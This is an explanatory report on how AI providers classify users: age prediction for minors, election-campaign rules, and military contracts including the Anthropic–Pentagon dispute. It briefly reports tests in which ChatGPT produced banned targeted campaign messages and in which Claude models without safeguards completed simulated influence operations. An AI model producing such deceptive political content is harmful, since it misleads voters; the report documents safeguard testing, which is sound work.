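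When Anthropic disables a suspected minor's account, the user gets an email with a link to Yoti, an age-checking company. Yoti can estimate the user's age from a selfie, check a photographed ID, or accept proof from its own identity app that the user is over 18. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail, and reinstates users who pass. This is more private than OpenAI's method, which gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. But an adult flagged by Anthropic can't use their account while the check is pending, whereas an adult flagged by OpenAI can ignore the prompt and keep using their account with teen limits, unless OpenAI specifically requires a check.

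Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes how Claude treated apparent teenagers early in the year. Testers opened accounts with false adult ages and wrote as users aged 13 to 17. Claude often asked about age before discussing sensitive subjects, and when testers dodged the question, it replied as if they were teenagers. But it asked inconsistently in response to similar prompts, and it usually did not carry its suspicion into a new chat. Testers could also delete information about their age from the profile that Claude keeps of each user. Anthropic did not remove the accounts, even when there was substantial evidence that a teenager was using them.

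Testing ended on 25 February, before Anthropic published its May procedure, so the last finding may be out of date. The other findings concern the model itself. More training would solve only part of the problem, because a model that detects signs that a user may be a minor can change its answers only in that chat. A system outside the model has to record the suspicion on the user's account for it to carry over to the next chat.

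### "Adult mode" and the 12% figure

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, a feature known as "adult mode". OpenAI planned to use age prediction to keep minors out of it. The company first scheduled the launch for December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-estimation software had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The same report said about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. If the error rate applied to all of them, the software would have classed about 12 million minors as adults.

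The words "at times" suggest that the rate varied, and OpenAI may have improved the software since. Some retellings omit "at times", including Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. Neither OpenAI's January post nor its help page gives an error rate.

It is also unclear which minors the 12% refers to. Many teenagers give their real age at sign-up, so OpenAI doesn't need a prediction to find them. If the 12% is a share of all minors, and half of all minors give their real age, then the missed accounts all belong to the other half, and the software misses 24% of that half. If OpenAI measured the rate only on minors who had lied about their age, then the software misses 12% of that group, and the total number of missed minors would be smaller than 12 million.

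The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports an error rate of about 10% in internal tests and takes it to mean that one user in ten could be put in the wrong group. This differs from the Journal's figure because an error rate for all users combines missed minors with wrongly flagged adults. Since most users are adults, it mainly reflects mistakes about adults.

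OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed adult mode in January. Its members expected minors to find ways to access it, and one warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". In early March the company postponed the launch, and later that month the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the feature indefinitely. The age-estimation software was only one reason. Engineers also struggled to stop the models from producing illegal scenarios, and some investors thought the likely revenue was too small to justify the risk. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

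Because OpenAI shelved adult mode, misclassifying a minor as an adult does less harm, but the software is no more accurate. A 14-year-old classified as an adult gets ChatGPT's ordinary answers, not erotica. If OpenAI revives the feature, the same miss rate will do more harm.

### How many of the flags are wrong

Since OpenAI first tested the system, adults have complained of being misclassified as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, including paying subscribers, who were put in the teen version. One Reddit user called the feature a "Great way to force people to upload selfies". Complaints like these can't show how often the error occurs.

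Wrong flags could be common even if the software is fairly good. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the software misses 12% of the minors, the Journal's figure, and flags 5% of the adults. The 5% is an assumption, since OpenAI has not published the real number. The software would then flag 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of its 133 flags would be wrong.

The proportion of minors in the example is realistic for ChatGPT. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, and 100 million minors would be about a tenth of those. If the assumed 5% error rate for adults were right, OpenAI would be wrongly flagging around 45 million adults.

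OpenAI can change these numbers without improving the software. A system of this kind typically gives each account a score, and the company chooses a threshold above which it treats the account as a minor's. A high threshold flags only accounts that look very young, and a low one flags many doubtful cases. Here is how that might look for the same 1,000 accounts. All the rates are assumptions except the 12%:

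| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 30% | 1% | 70 | 9 | 11% |
| Middle | 12% | 5% | 88 | 45 | 34% |
| Low | 4% | 15% | 96 | 135 | 58% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 18 more minors and flags 36 more adults, or two adults for each extra minor. Lowering it from middle to low catches only eight more minors and flags 90 more adults, or about eleven for each. The last few minors are hard to find because their behaviour looks like an adult's, so a threshold low enough to catch them also flags many adults.

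Whether eleven adults per minor is too many depends on what happens to the adults. A company might accept that ratio if the adults only get a stricter chatbot until they take a selfie, particularly if users classed as adults could use adult mode. It probably shouldn't accept it if each of those adults loses their account.

The share of users who are minors matters as much as the threshold. Common Sense Media notes that relatively few teenagers report using Claude directly. Suppose minors hold 200 of every 10,000 Claude accounts, or 2%, and Anthropic used software with the middle row's error rates. It would flag 176 minors and 490 adults, so nearly three quarters of the flags would be wrong. Anthropic would then need a higher threshold than OpenAI, because its flags would be wrong more often and acting on them does more damage. For the same reasons, it makes sense that Anthropic reviews flags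 before closing accounts.

An accuracy test with equal numbers of minors and adults can hide all of this. With 500 of each, the same software would flag 440 minors and 25 adults, so only about 5% of its flags would be wrong. A company that reported this figure would give a misleading picture of its service, even though the figure is correct for the test.

### Estimating age from faces and from text

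The selfie check also makes errors. The US standards agency NIST tested six face-based age estimators in 2024, and the most accurate was off by an average of about three years on visa photographs. The Australian government ran a trial of age checks before barring under-16s from social media, and the national broadcaster ABC reported in June 2025 that face scans could estimate school students' ages within an 18-month range in only 85% of cases.

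Errors of that size hardly matter for a 40-year-old or a nine-year-old, but the software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A company can add a margin, for example by clearing only people whose estimated age is 25 or more and asking everyone else for ID. This is another threshold, with the same tradeoff as before. It stops most 17-year-olds but also requires ID from many people in their early twenties, some of whom won't have any.

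A weak selfie check can undo part of the behavioural screening. In the example of 1,000 accounts, the software missed 12 minors and flagged the other 88. If ten of those 88 took the selfie check and three passed, 15 minors would be treated as adults. At OpenAI, those three would also be exempt from further predictions.

Researchers are also trying to estimate age from conversation alone. The system in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) uses no account data, device data or facial images. It first decides whether to estimate age from a stretch of dialogue. If it does, it outputs a label (minor or adult), a confidence score, and the supporting evidence from the dialogue. The researchers revise the harness (the instructions and software around the language model) without retraining the model itself, and a review step checks the revisions.

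A system could reduce wrong flags by estimating age only in conversations that already contain some hint that the user is a minor. Minors would make up a larger share of the conversations it checks, so each flag would be more likely to be right. But the system would miss minors whose conversations contain no hint.

The recorded evidence would also help in an appeal. An adult flagged by OpenAI's present system learns only that a prediction has changed. A reviewer with a quotation from the conversation could see that "my homework" belonged to the user's daughter. But a system that records this evidence has to read conversations closely, which reveals much more about a person than account age and hours of use do.

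### Age signals from app stores and operating systems

Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that new laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the result with app developers. If Apple's or Google's store reports that a user is under 18, Anthropic stops that person from opening a Claude account or signing in to an existing one through the mobile app. Anthropic is introducing the restriction state by state.

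Utah passed the first of these laws in 2025. It requires the app store to verify a user's age group and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. California's law, signed in October 2025 and taking effect in January 2027, instead requires the operating system to ask for an age or date of birth when someone sets up a device. The operating system then passes apps an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. Nobody has to check the answer, so the bracket can be wrong if the person setting up the device lies. This may still be an improvement on an age box in each app, because a parent often sets up a young child's phone and has no reason to lie.

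Apple and Google know things that Anthropic doesn't, such as whether a user's account belongs to a family group and which payment card is linked to it. One age check can also serve every app on the phone, so the user doesn't have to send a passport to each one. Sharing an age bracket also reveals less than sharing a passport.

A mistake in the age signal from Apple or Google affects every app that uses it. If a parent entered the wrong birth year for a child who is now 18, Claude and the other apps will all treat that person as a minor. Anthropic can't correct the error, so it sends users to Apple or Google, where those in a family group may need a parent to change the record.

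As Anthropic describes it, the block applies only in the app, so a minor can avoid it by opening Claude in a web browser. Anthropic must then rely on the checkbox at sign-up and whatever its classifiers detect. When a minor uses Claude through another company's app, the app store sends the age signal to that company, and Anthropic sees only the app's traffic.

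## Recognising political campaign work from its content

No single fact shows that someone is doing campaign work in the way a date of birth shows that someone is a minor. Paid staff, volunteers and supporters all write to voters, often in ordinary persuasive prose. OpenAI's and Anthropic's election rules now mostly regulate what users do rather than what role they hold.

### The present rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from voting. Taken literally, the clause would stop a campaign from using ChatGPT to plan a rally. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page, defines campaigning more narrowly, as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot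 measure. Campaign staff may use the models for internal memos, budgets and data analysis, and for help with a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use the models to produce campaign emails and texts, run a chatbot that talks to voters, or decide which voter should get which message.

Anthropic no longer bans campaigning as such. Its *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November, lets a campaign use Claude to write to voters as long as the campaign doesn't mislead them, hide who is behind the message, or conceal the artificial origin of bulk automated messages.

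| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing to voters for a candidate | Not allowed at scale, or in versions for different groups | Allowed if honest about content and source |
| Lobbying | Not allowed; the help page defines only campaigning | Allowed, but not with hidden sponsors |
| Imitating a candidate | Not allowed; separate rules cover fake endorsements and confusing use of a likeness without consent | Not allowed if the content falsely appears to come from the candidate |
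| Choosing which voters get which message | Not allowed | No specific rule |

Google and Meta have published much less about political uses of their models. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared the companies' plans in June. Google's elections page covered deception in search, advertising and YouTube, but not rules against making deceptive political content with Gemini. Meta's elections statement did not cover safeguards for its Meta AI assistant or its downloadable Llama models, although Llama's terms forbid creating or promoting disinformation. Among smaller companies, Bernard found that Perplexity bans use for political campaigns and that xAI has no clear election policy.

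OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses on campaigning ban uses rather than kinds of user, although people often describe them as bans on political campaigns. OpenAI applies its restrictions to all users, "not only official campaigns or registered advocacy organizations", and Anthropic states that it does not exclude any industry as such.

The user's role still matters in the rules on impersonation. A press secretary may write a statement in her candidate's voice, but if a rival's staffer asks for the same statement and publishes it, that is impersonation. The difference is whether the candidate agreed, which the text of the request can't establish.

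### How the rules have changed since 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic listed political campaigning and lobbying among the business uses it prohibited. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), the June version, was much broader and barred all users from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Read literally, this ruled out help with a school essay arguing for longer holidays.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) reports that users complained the blanket rule had limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 the company allowed honest campaign content but still banned personalised targeting of voters based on individual data. That ban lasted 14 months. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts and found that Anthropic had removed the targeting clause. Anthropic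 also gathered its rules on fake accounts and concealed sponsors into a new section that covers both political and commercial deception.

Anthropic has also lowered its standard of proof. It used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation, and now it can act if it only suspects one. It has added warnings and limits on use to its list of penalties, so a user it wrongly suspects won't necessarily lose their account.

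OpenAI's wording has changed several times. According to *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a thread on the company's developer forum, early versions barred political use outright and gave fundraising emails as an example. Then Kim Malfacini, who worked on OpenAI's rules, told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that the company was trying to stop only "the scaled use". After the newspaper contacted OpenAI, the company changed the rule to specify high volumes of campaign material. In January 2024 it said that it did not allow people to build applications for campaigning or lobbying. By November 2025 OpenAI's *Usage policies* listed "political campaigning" without qualification, and the help page now refers to scale again.

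### One letter, five people

Suppose five people each send a model an identical request for a one-page letter urging suburban women to vote for a particular candidate for Congress. The table assumes that everything in the letter is true.

| Who asks | What happens to the letter | OpenAI's rules | Anthropic's rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign staffer | The campaign mails it to 40,000 women | Not allowed | Allowed |
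| Volunteer | She gives it to 12 neighbours | Unclear | Allowed |
| Consultant | It goes out as one of 30 versions, for one of her nine clients | Not allowed | Allowed if the sponsor is open |
| Student | He hands it in for a course on persuasion | Allowed | Allowed |
| Journalist | She prints it in an article about chatbots | Probably allowed, with a complication | Allowed |

The volunteer's case is unclear. OpenAI forbids segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a human reviews them first, and she distributes a letter aimed at one segment. But the definition of campaigning requires scale, and she distributes only 12 copies. The journalist isn't campaigning, but testing whether the ban works might break OpenAI's separate rule against "unsolicited safety testing".

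The request is identical in all five cases, so the model cannot tell them apart. It could ask what the letter is for, but the staffer can say it is homework. A model that refused whenever someone mentioned a campaign would mainly turn away honest staffers.

Better software for reading text would not fix this. Suppose that 100 people ask for such a letter in a day and ten of them work for campaigns. A classifier that recognised every letter, and treated everyone who asked for one as a campaign worker, would be wrong about 90 people. OpenAI's age software makes mistakes partly because its clues are weak, so stronger clues would help it. Here, even perfectly clear text would not show whether the person asking works for a campaign.

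### Signals outside the letter

Other evidence builds up over many requests, and a provider can see some of it at the level of the account.

Volume is the simplest sign of campaign work, since few students need 5,000 letters within a week. But a campaign consultant may also write marketing emails for dentists and furniture shops, so her account is busy all year. A provider would have to count her election messages separately, which means classifying the content of everything she sends.

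A request to rewrite the letter for veterans, then retirees, then young renters also suggests campaign work, since campaigns divide voters this way. Academics who study persuasion do this too, though they usually don't need the finished versions to reach voters.

A voter file is stronger evidence. American states keep voter registers that list names, addresses and which elections each person voted in (but not whom they voted for), and campaigns can usually obtain them. Someone who uploads such a file and asks for a letter to each person on it is almost certainly doing outreach. Reporters and political scientists use the same files but mostly want counts and charts. A campaign can avoid sharing the file by selecting voters with its own software and giving the model only a description, such as "suburban women aged 40 to 55".

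The best evidence probably comes from connected tools. If a model can operate a bulk email or texting service, the provider can see the letter being sent, which matters because OpenAI's rule depends largely on distribution. The provider loses this evidence if the staffer copies the letter into the mailing program by hand. It also loses it if the campaign's own software requests the text through the API and then sends it, because the provider sees only a request for a letter.

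All of these signals are evidence of mass messaging, but they would not distinguish a paid staffer from a volunteer who runs the same mailing. OpenAI's rule treats the two alike, so it is easier to enforce than a ban on campaign workers would be.

### The 2023 test and Dean.Bot

In August 2023 the Washington Post tested OpenAI's ban, which at the time covered campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. It asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump and a case to persuade a city dweller in their twenties to vote for Joe Biden. ChatGPT wrote both. Malfacini told the Post that OpenAI was working on its safeguards but did not want to block harmless material, such as disease-prevention campaigns or marketing for small businesses.

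Both requests named a demographic group and a candidate, so their wording alone broke the rule, and OpenAI could have blocked them without knowing who was asking. The test is good evidence that OpenAI wasn't blocking such requests, but weaker evidence about whether it would have noticed a real campaign making thousands of them.

Dean.Bot was a chatbot that answered voters' questions in the voice of Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman challenging Biden in the presidential primaries. The start-up Delphi built it on OpenAI's models for a pro-Phillips super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited money but may not coordinate its spending with the candidate). The chatbot carried a notice that it was an AI tool. In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI removed Delphi's account for breaking its rules on campaigning and on impersonating people without their consent.

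OpenAI needed no detection software for this, because the bot was public and named after the candidate, and the Post had written about it before OpenAI closed the account. The penalty fell on Delphi because it held the account and the super PAC had none. According to the Post, the super PAC had already asked Delphi to switch to open-source models after the newspaper raised OpenAI's rules, but the bot then went offline.

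Dean.Bot would still break OpenAI's rules, which forbid public-facing campaign chatbots. Anthropic's current policy might allow a similar bot if it disclosed at the start of each chat that it was an AI, but a bot built without the candidate's permission could count as falsely speaking on his behalf.

The Mozilla Foundation tested the ban after OpenAI's January announcement. It used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to generate personalised ads about the US election for invented voters, which took "maybe 5 minutes". Mozilla concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing its policies. Like the Post's test, this one was too small to show what OpenAI did about heavy use.

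Journalists or researchers exposed all of these problems, and the New York Times's questions led to a change in the rule itself. These cases probably exaggerate how much of the detection work journalists and researchers do, because a provider that closes a campaign's account without announcing it doesn't make the news.

### The 2026 midterms

OpenAI entered the November elections with bans on mass campaign messages and on political advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also describes a new measure for images. If a user asks for a picture of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, ChatGPT now draws it in a cartoon style so that people are less likely to mistake it for a photograph. The measure depends only on what the picture shows, so OpenAI can apply it to everyone.

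Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test of 600 prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, including requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which is about one mistake. Many of the campaign requests would have counted as harmful under the 2024 policy. The scores therefore measure how well Claude follows a rule against deception, and can't show whether it recognises campaign work.

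The models did worse in longer conversations. When Anthropic simulated influence operations (covert efforts to sway opinion, for instance through fake personas) over several turns, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. Anthropic also tested whether models could run such an operation by themselves. Its latest models at the time refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but without them Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half. Anthropic designed and graded these tests itself and has since released newer models.

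Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an October analysis of 250,000 real conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, were about elections or voting, and requests that broke the election rules appeared in about 0.002%. If the 0.002% is a share of the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double the estimate.

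A count of conversations is also a poor measure of campaign activity. A staffer who has Claude write 500 targeted letters in one conversation counts once, the same as someone who asks for a single misleading post. And a campaign that wanted to automate its mail would probably use the API, which an analysis of the consumer app leaves out.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that misuse stayed rare through the election. On Election Day, 3 November, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, and most people wanted information. Anthropic's ban on personalised voter targeting was in force throughout the midterms and lapsed nine days after Election Day.

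Some political committees used AI openly. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke words that the real Schumer had given to a news outlet. A small label disclosed the use of AI. Making the video with OpenAI's tools would probably have broken the company's rule on likenesses, since Schumer had not consented, though the committee could have pointed to the label to argue that viewers would not be confused.

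Dean.Bot is probably still the clearest public example of a provider acting against a declared political group. OpenAI's October update says the company can restrict or end access for election abuse, but it does not name any campaign penalised in this way.

### Protecting elections and burdening small campaigns

OpenAI defends its limits as a way to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. The main worry is that models make persuasion very cheap. A campaign that could once afford three versions of a letter can now write one for every voter, stressing lower taxes to one household and better schools to the next. Each letter might be accurate, but voters couldn't easily compare what the candidate had emphasised to each of them. OpenAI's rule against segmented messages would prohibit this, but Anthropic's rules against deception probably would not.

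A limit on scale is also less contentious to enforce, because the provider can count emails instead of judging whether political claims are true. Anthropic forbids misleading information about candidates, parties and policies, so it has to judge, through classifiers or staff, whether a claim about someone's tax plan is misleading. Bernard notes that people on the right already accuse AI companies' models of bias against conservative views.

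The main objection is that the burden falls on small campaigns. A Senate campaign has writers, consultants and mailing software, and it can run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no provider can monitor its use. A school board candidate may have only a laptop and a spouse's help. OpenAI can reply that it allows the work that takes up most of a small campaign's time, such as planning, compliance and translation. But email is one of the cheapest ways for a small campaign to reach people, and OpenAI lists campaign emails among its examples of prohibited uses. It is unclear from the help page whether a message to 300 supporters counts as "scaled".

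However, lifting the ban might not help small campaigns much. Writing is only part of the cost of reaching voters, and larger campaigns would still have more money for postage, advertising and voter data. If both sides could write unlimited letters, the one that could afford to send more would probably gain more.

The stakes may be highest in small races. Anthropic found that users mostly asked Claude for facts about the midterms, but requests for help deciding how to vote were far more common in contests that get little attention, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Voters in those contests often have little other information, so a candidate's letter does more good if it is honest and more harm if it is not.

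There is little evidence that the bans hurt small campaigns in particular. The complaints Anthropic cited when it relaxed its rules in 2025 were about research, education and political writing in general. The evidence that the bans have protected an election is no stronger, and the 2023 test suggests that OpenAI's ban did little at the time to stop anyone who simply asked. It most likely hindered volunteers who had read the rules and followed them.

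## Military users: a known customer and a hidden use

A defence ministry that wants a model on its classified networks has to sign a contract, so the provider knows who its customer is. It usually cannot see what the customer does, because soldiers and analysts send their prompts over networks that the provider's staff cannot enter. This reverses the problem of the campaign letter, where OpenAI could read every word without learning who wanted it. (Armed forces that a provider refuses to serve have to hide who they are, for example by buying access from a reseller.)

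### From banning armies to banning uses

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses. Read literally, this covered all military work, including an army's dentistry. OpenAI deleted the phrase that month, as the news site The Intercept noticed, but kept a ban on developing weapons and harming people. The company said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By late 2025, its general policy banned making, buying or using weapons, and allowed national security and intelligence work only with OpenAI's approval.

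The licence for Meta's downloadable Llama models forbade use in "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". Meta kept this ban but in November 2024 exempted American agencies, their defence contractors and some close allies. In 2025 it extended the exemption to more allied governments and NATO.

Anthropic wrote separate terms for the US military, which became public through a lawsuit. The version in force in January 2026 had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). That version permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without human supervision.

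OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026. OpenAI says the contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", but the company has three red lines, reproduced in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. They rule out using the system for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. After protests from users and staff, OpenAI added that the military shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use it.

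Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, doubts that these limits restrict much. Because of the word "intentionally", they may not cover information about Americans that turns up during a broader task. And because the contract defines its limits by reference to existing law, the government interprets them.

In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. A year later, Elon Musk's xAI was the only provider that had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", according to *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* (Gioino, 2026). In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (formerly Defense), ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services within 180 days. That deadline passed in July, so any company that sells AI to the Pentagon today has presumably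 accepted the clause.

Most of these rules now combine a use ban with an allowlist of governments. Under Anthropic's January terms, for example, the American military, but not a private customer, could use Claude to plan a cyberattack. The provider can easily check whether a customer is on the list, since the governments on it are parties to the contract, but it is much harder to check whether they keep to the remaining limits.

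### A nurse, a payroll clerk and an analyst

Suppose three people want help from a model. One is a nurse who draws up staff rotas at an army hospital. Another calculates overtime in the payroll office of a company that makes missiles. The third is a civilian at a consultancy that has a contract to summarise intercepted messages for a military command.

| User | Ban on armed forces as customers | Ban on weapons and harming people | Llama's wording |
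| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army nurse | Barred | Allowed | Barred, read literally |
| Payroll clerk | Allowed, since a manufacturer is not an army | Allowed | Probably barred, since it covers military industries |
| Civilian analyst | Unclear, since the account belongs to a consultancy | Depends on what the command does with her summaries | Barred |

The role ban excludes the harmless nurse but may allow the analyst, who is closest to the fighting. Extending it to defence contractors would cover the analyst but also the payroll clerk. The use ban gives sensible results for the nurse and the clerk, which is probably why providers moved towards it.

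The analyst is hard to classify under any rule that depends on use. Her request would look the same whether her summary went into a minister's briefing or helped an officer choose a building to bomb. Even someone watching her work might not know how the summary would be used, because that decision happens later and in another office.

Definitions also make these bans hard to apply. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on military robots, describes two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel. They reportedly use AI to produce long lists of targets, which a person approves before any strike. A ban on autonomous weapons does not cover them because a human makes the final decision, even though software does most of the choosing. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University makes a similar point about surveillance,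 where "whole armies of lawyers" work on what the law forbids.

A senior US official told Axios that negotiating such cases one by one would be unworkable for the Pentagon. Asaro says this complaint could mean either that the limits are impossible to define or that officials want the forbidden uses and prefer to call them a gray area.

### The Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026 American special forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a raid on Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that they had used Claude, which the Pentagon obtained through Palantir, a software company with many military contracts. Two sources told Axios that the military used Claude during the operation itself, not only to prepare for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*). Axios could not establish what Claude did. The military had previously used it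 to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

A conversation between Anthropic and Palantir then became more controversial than the use itself. The accounts of it differ:

- A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, in a way that implied it might disapprove.
- Gioino, citing The Hill, reports that an Anthropic official asked a senior Palantir executive how Claude had been used, and that the executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon.
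- Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon. It also denied discussing them with Palantir or other partners, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".
- NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) reports a different version of the denial, in which the talk with Palantir was about Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. This may be a mix-up with Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon, which were about exactly those limits.
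- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, stated in a court declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the propriety of the use.

Somebody at Anthropic probably did mention the raid to Palantir. The denial does not rule out a technical conversation, and Anthropic later suggested in court that there had been a misunderstanding. It is much less clear whether the question expressed disapproval. The California court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the question concerned Claude's abilities, the morality of the raid, or something else. Michael named no step that Anthropic had taken to stop the use, and he had written that the existing terms clearly permitted it. Before the government took any action against the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

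Anthropic had little means of finding out for itself how the military used its model. The court found it undisputed that the company cannot view the military's prompts. Claude Gov, the model it supplies, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Once a model is running on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

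A source nevertheless told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its policy. That confidence must have rested largely on what Palantir and the Pentagon told Anthropic. Asking Palantir was one of the few ways to check, but one reported question made officials doubt Anthropic as a supplier.

### From the raid to the appeals court

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing over an "all lawful uses" clause since the autumn of 2025, and the raid made the argument worse. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production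 Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

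The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August the California court ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to models the military was already running.

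On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one under a broader law from 2018. The majority opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), read that law to cover "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch, but the judges pointed out that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

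Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", read alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", requires deception. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured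 the executive. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

At the hearing in May, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic could build in restrictions on lawful uses that the department had no way to monitor, Courthouse News reported. If the majority's reading stands, a provider that enforces a use ban through training will face more legal risk in the United States than one that only writes the ban into a contract.

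### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, was able to withdraw its service. Its customer was Israel's defence ministry, and the dispute was over Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. In May 2025, after public criticism, Microsoft (2025) reported finding no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

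On 6 August the Guardian reported, in a joint investigation with the Israeli magazine +972, that Unit 8200 had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, since 2022. The unit had reportedly turned to Microsoft because it lacked the capacity to store a whole population's calls (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). By July, Microsoft servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

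Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, so the company opened a new review. Its president, Brad Smith, explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's files, because the company had promised its customers privacy. Microsoft's records showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. On 25 September Microsoft disabled a set of cloud storage and AI services for the unit.

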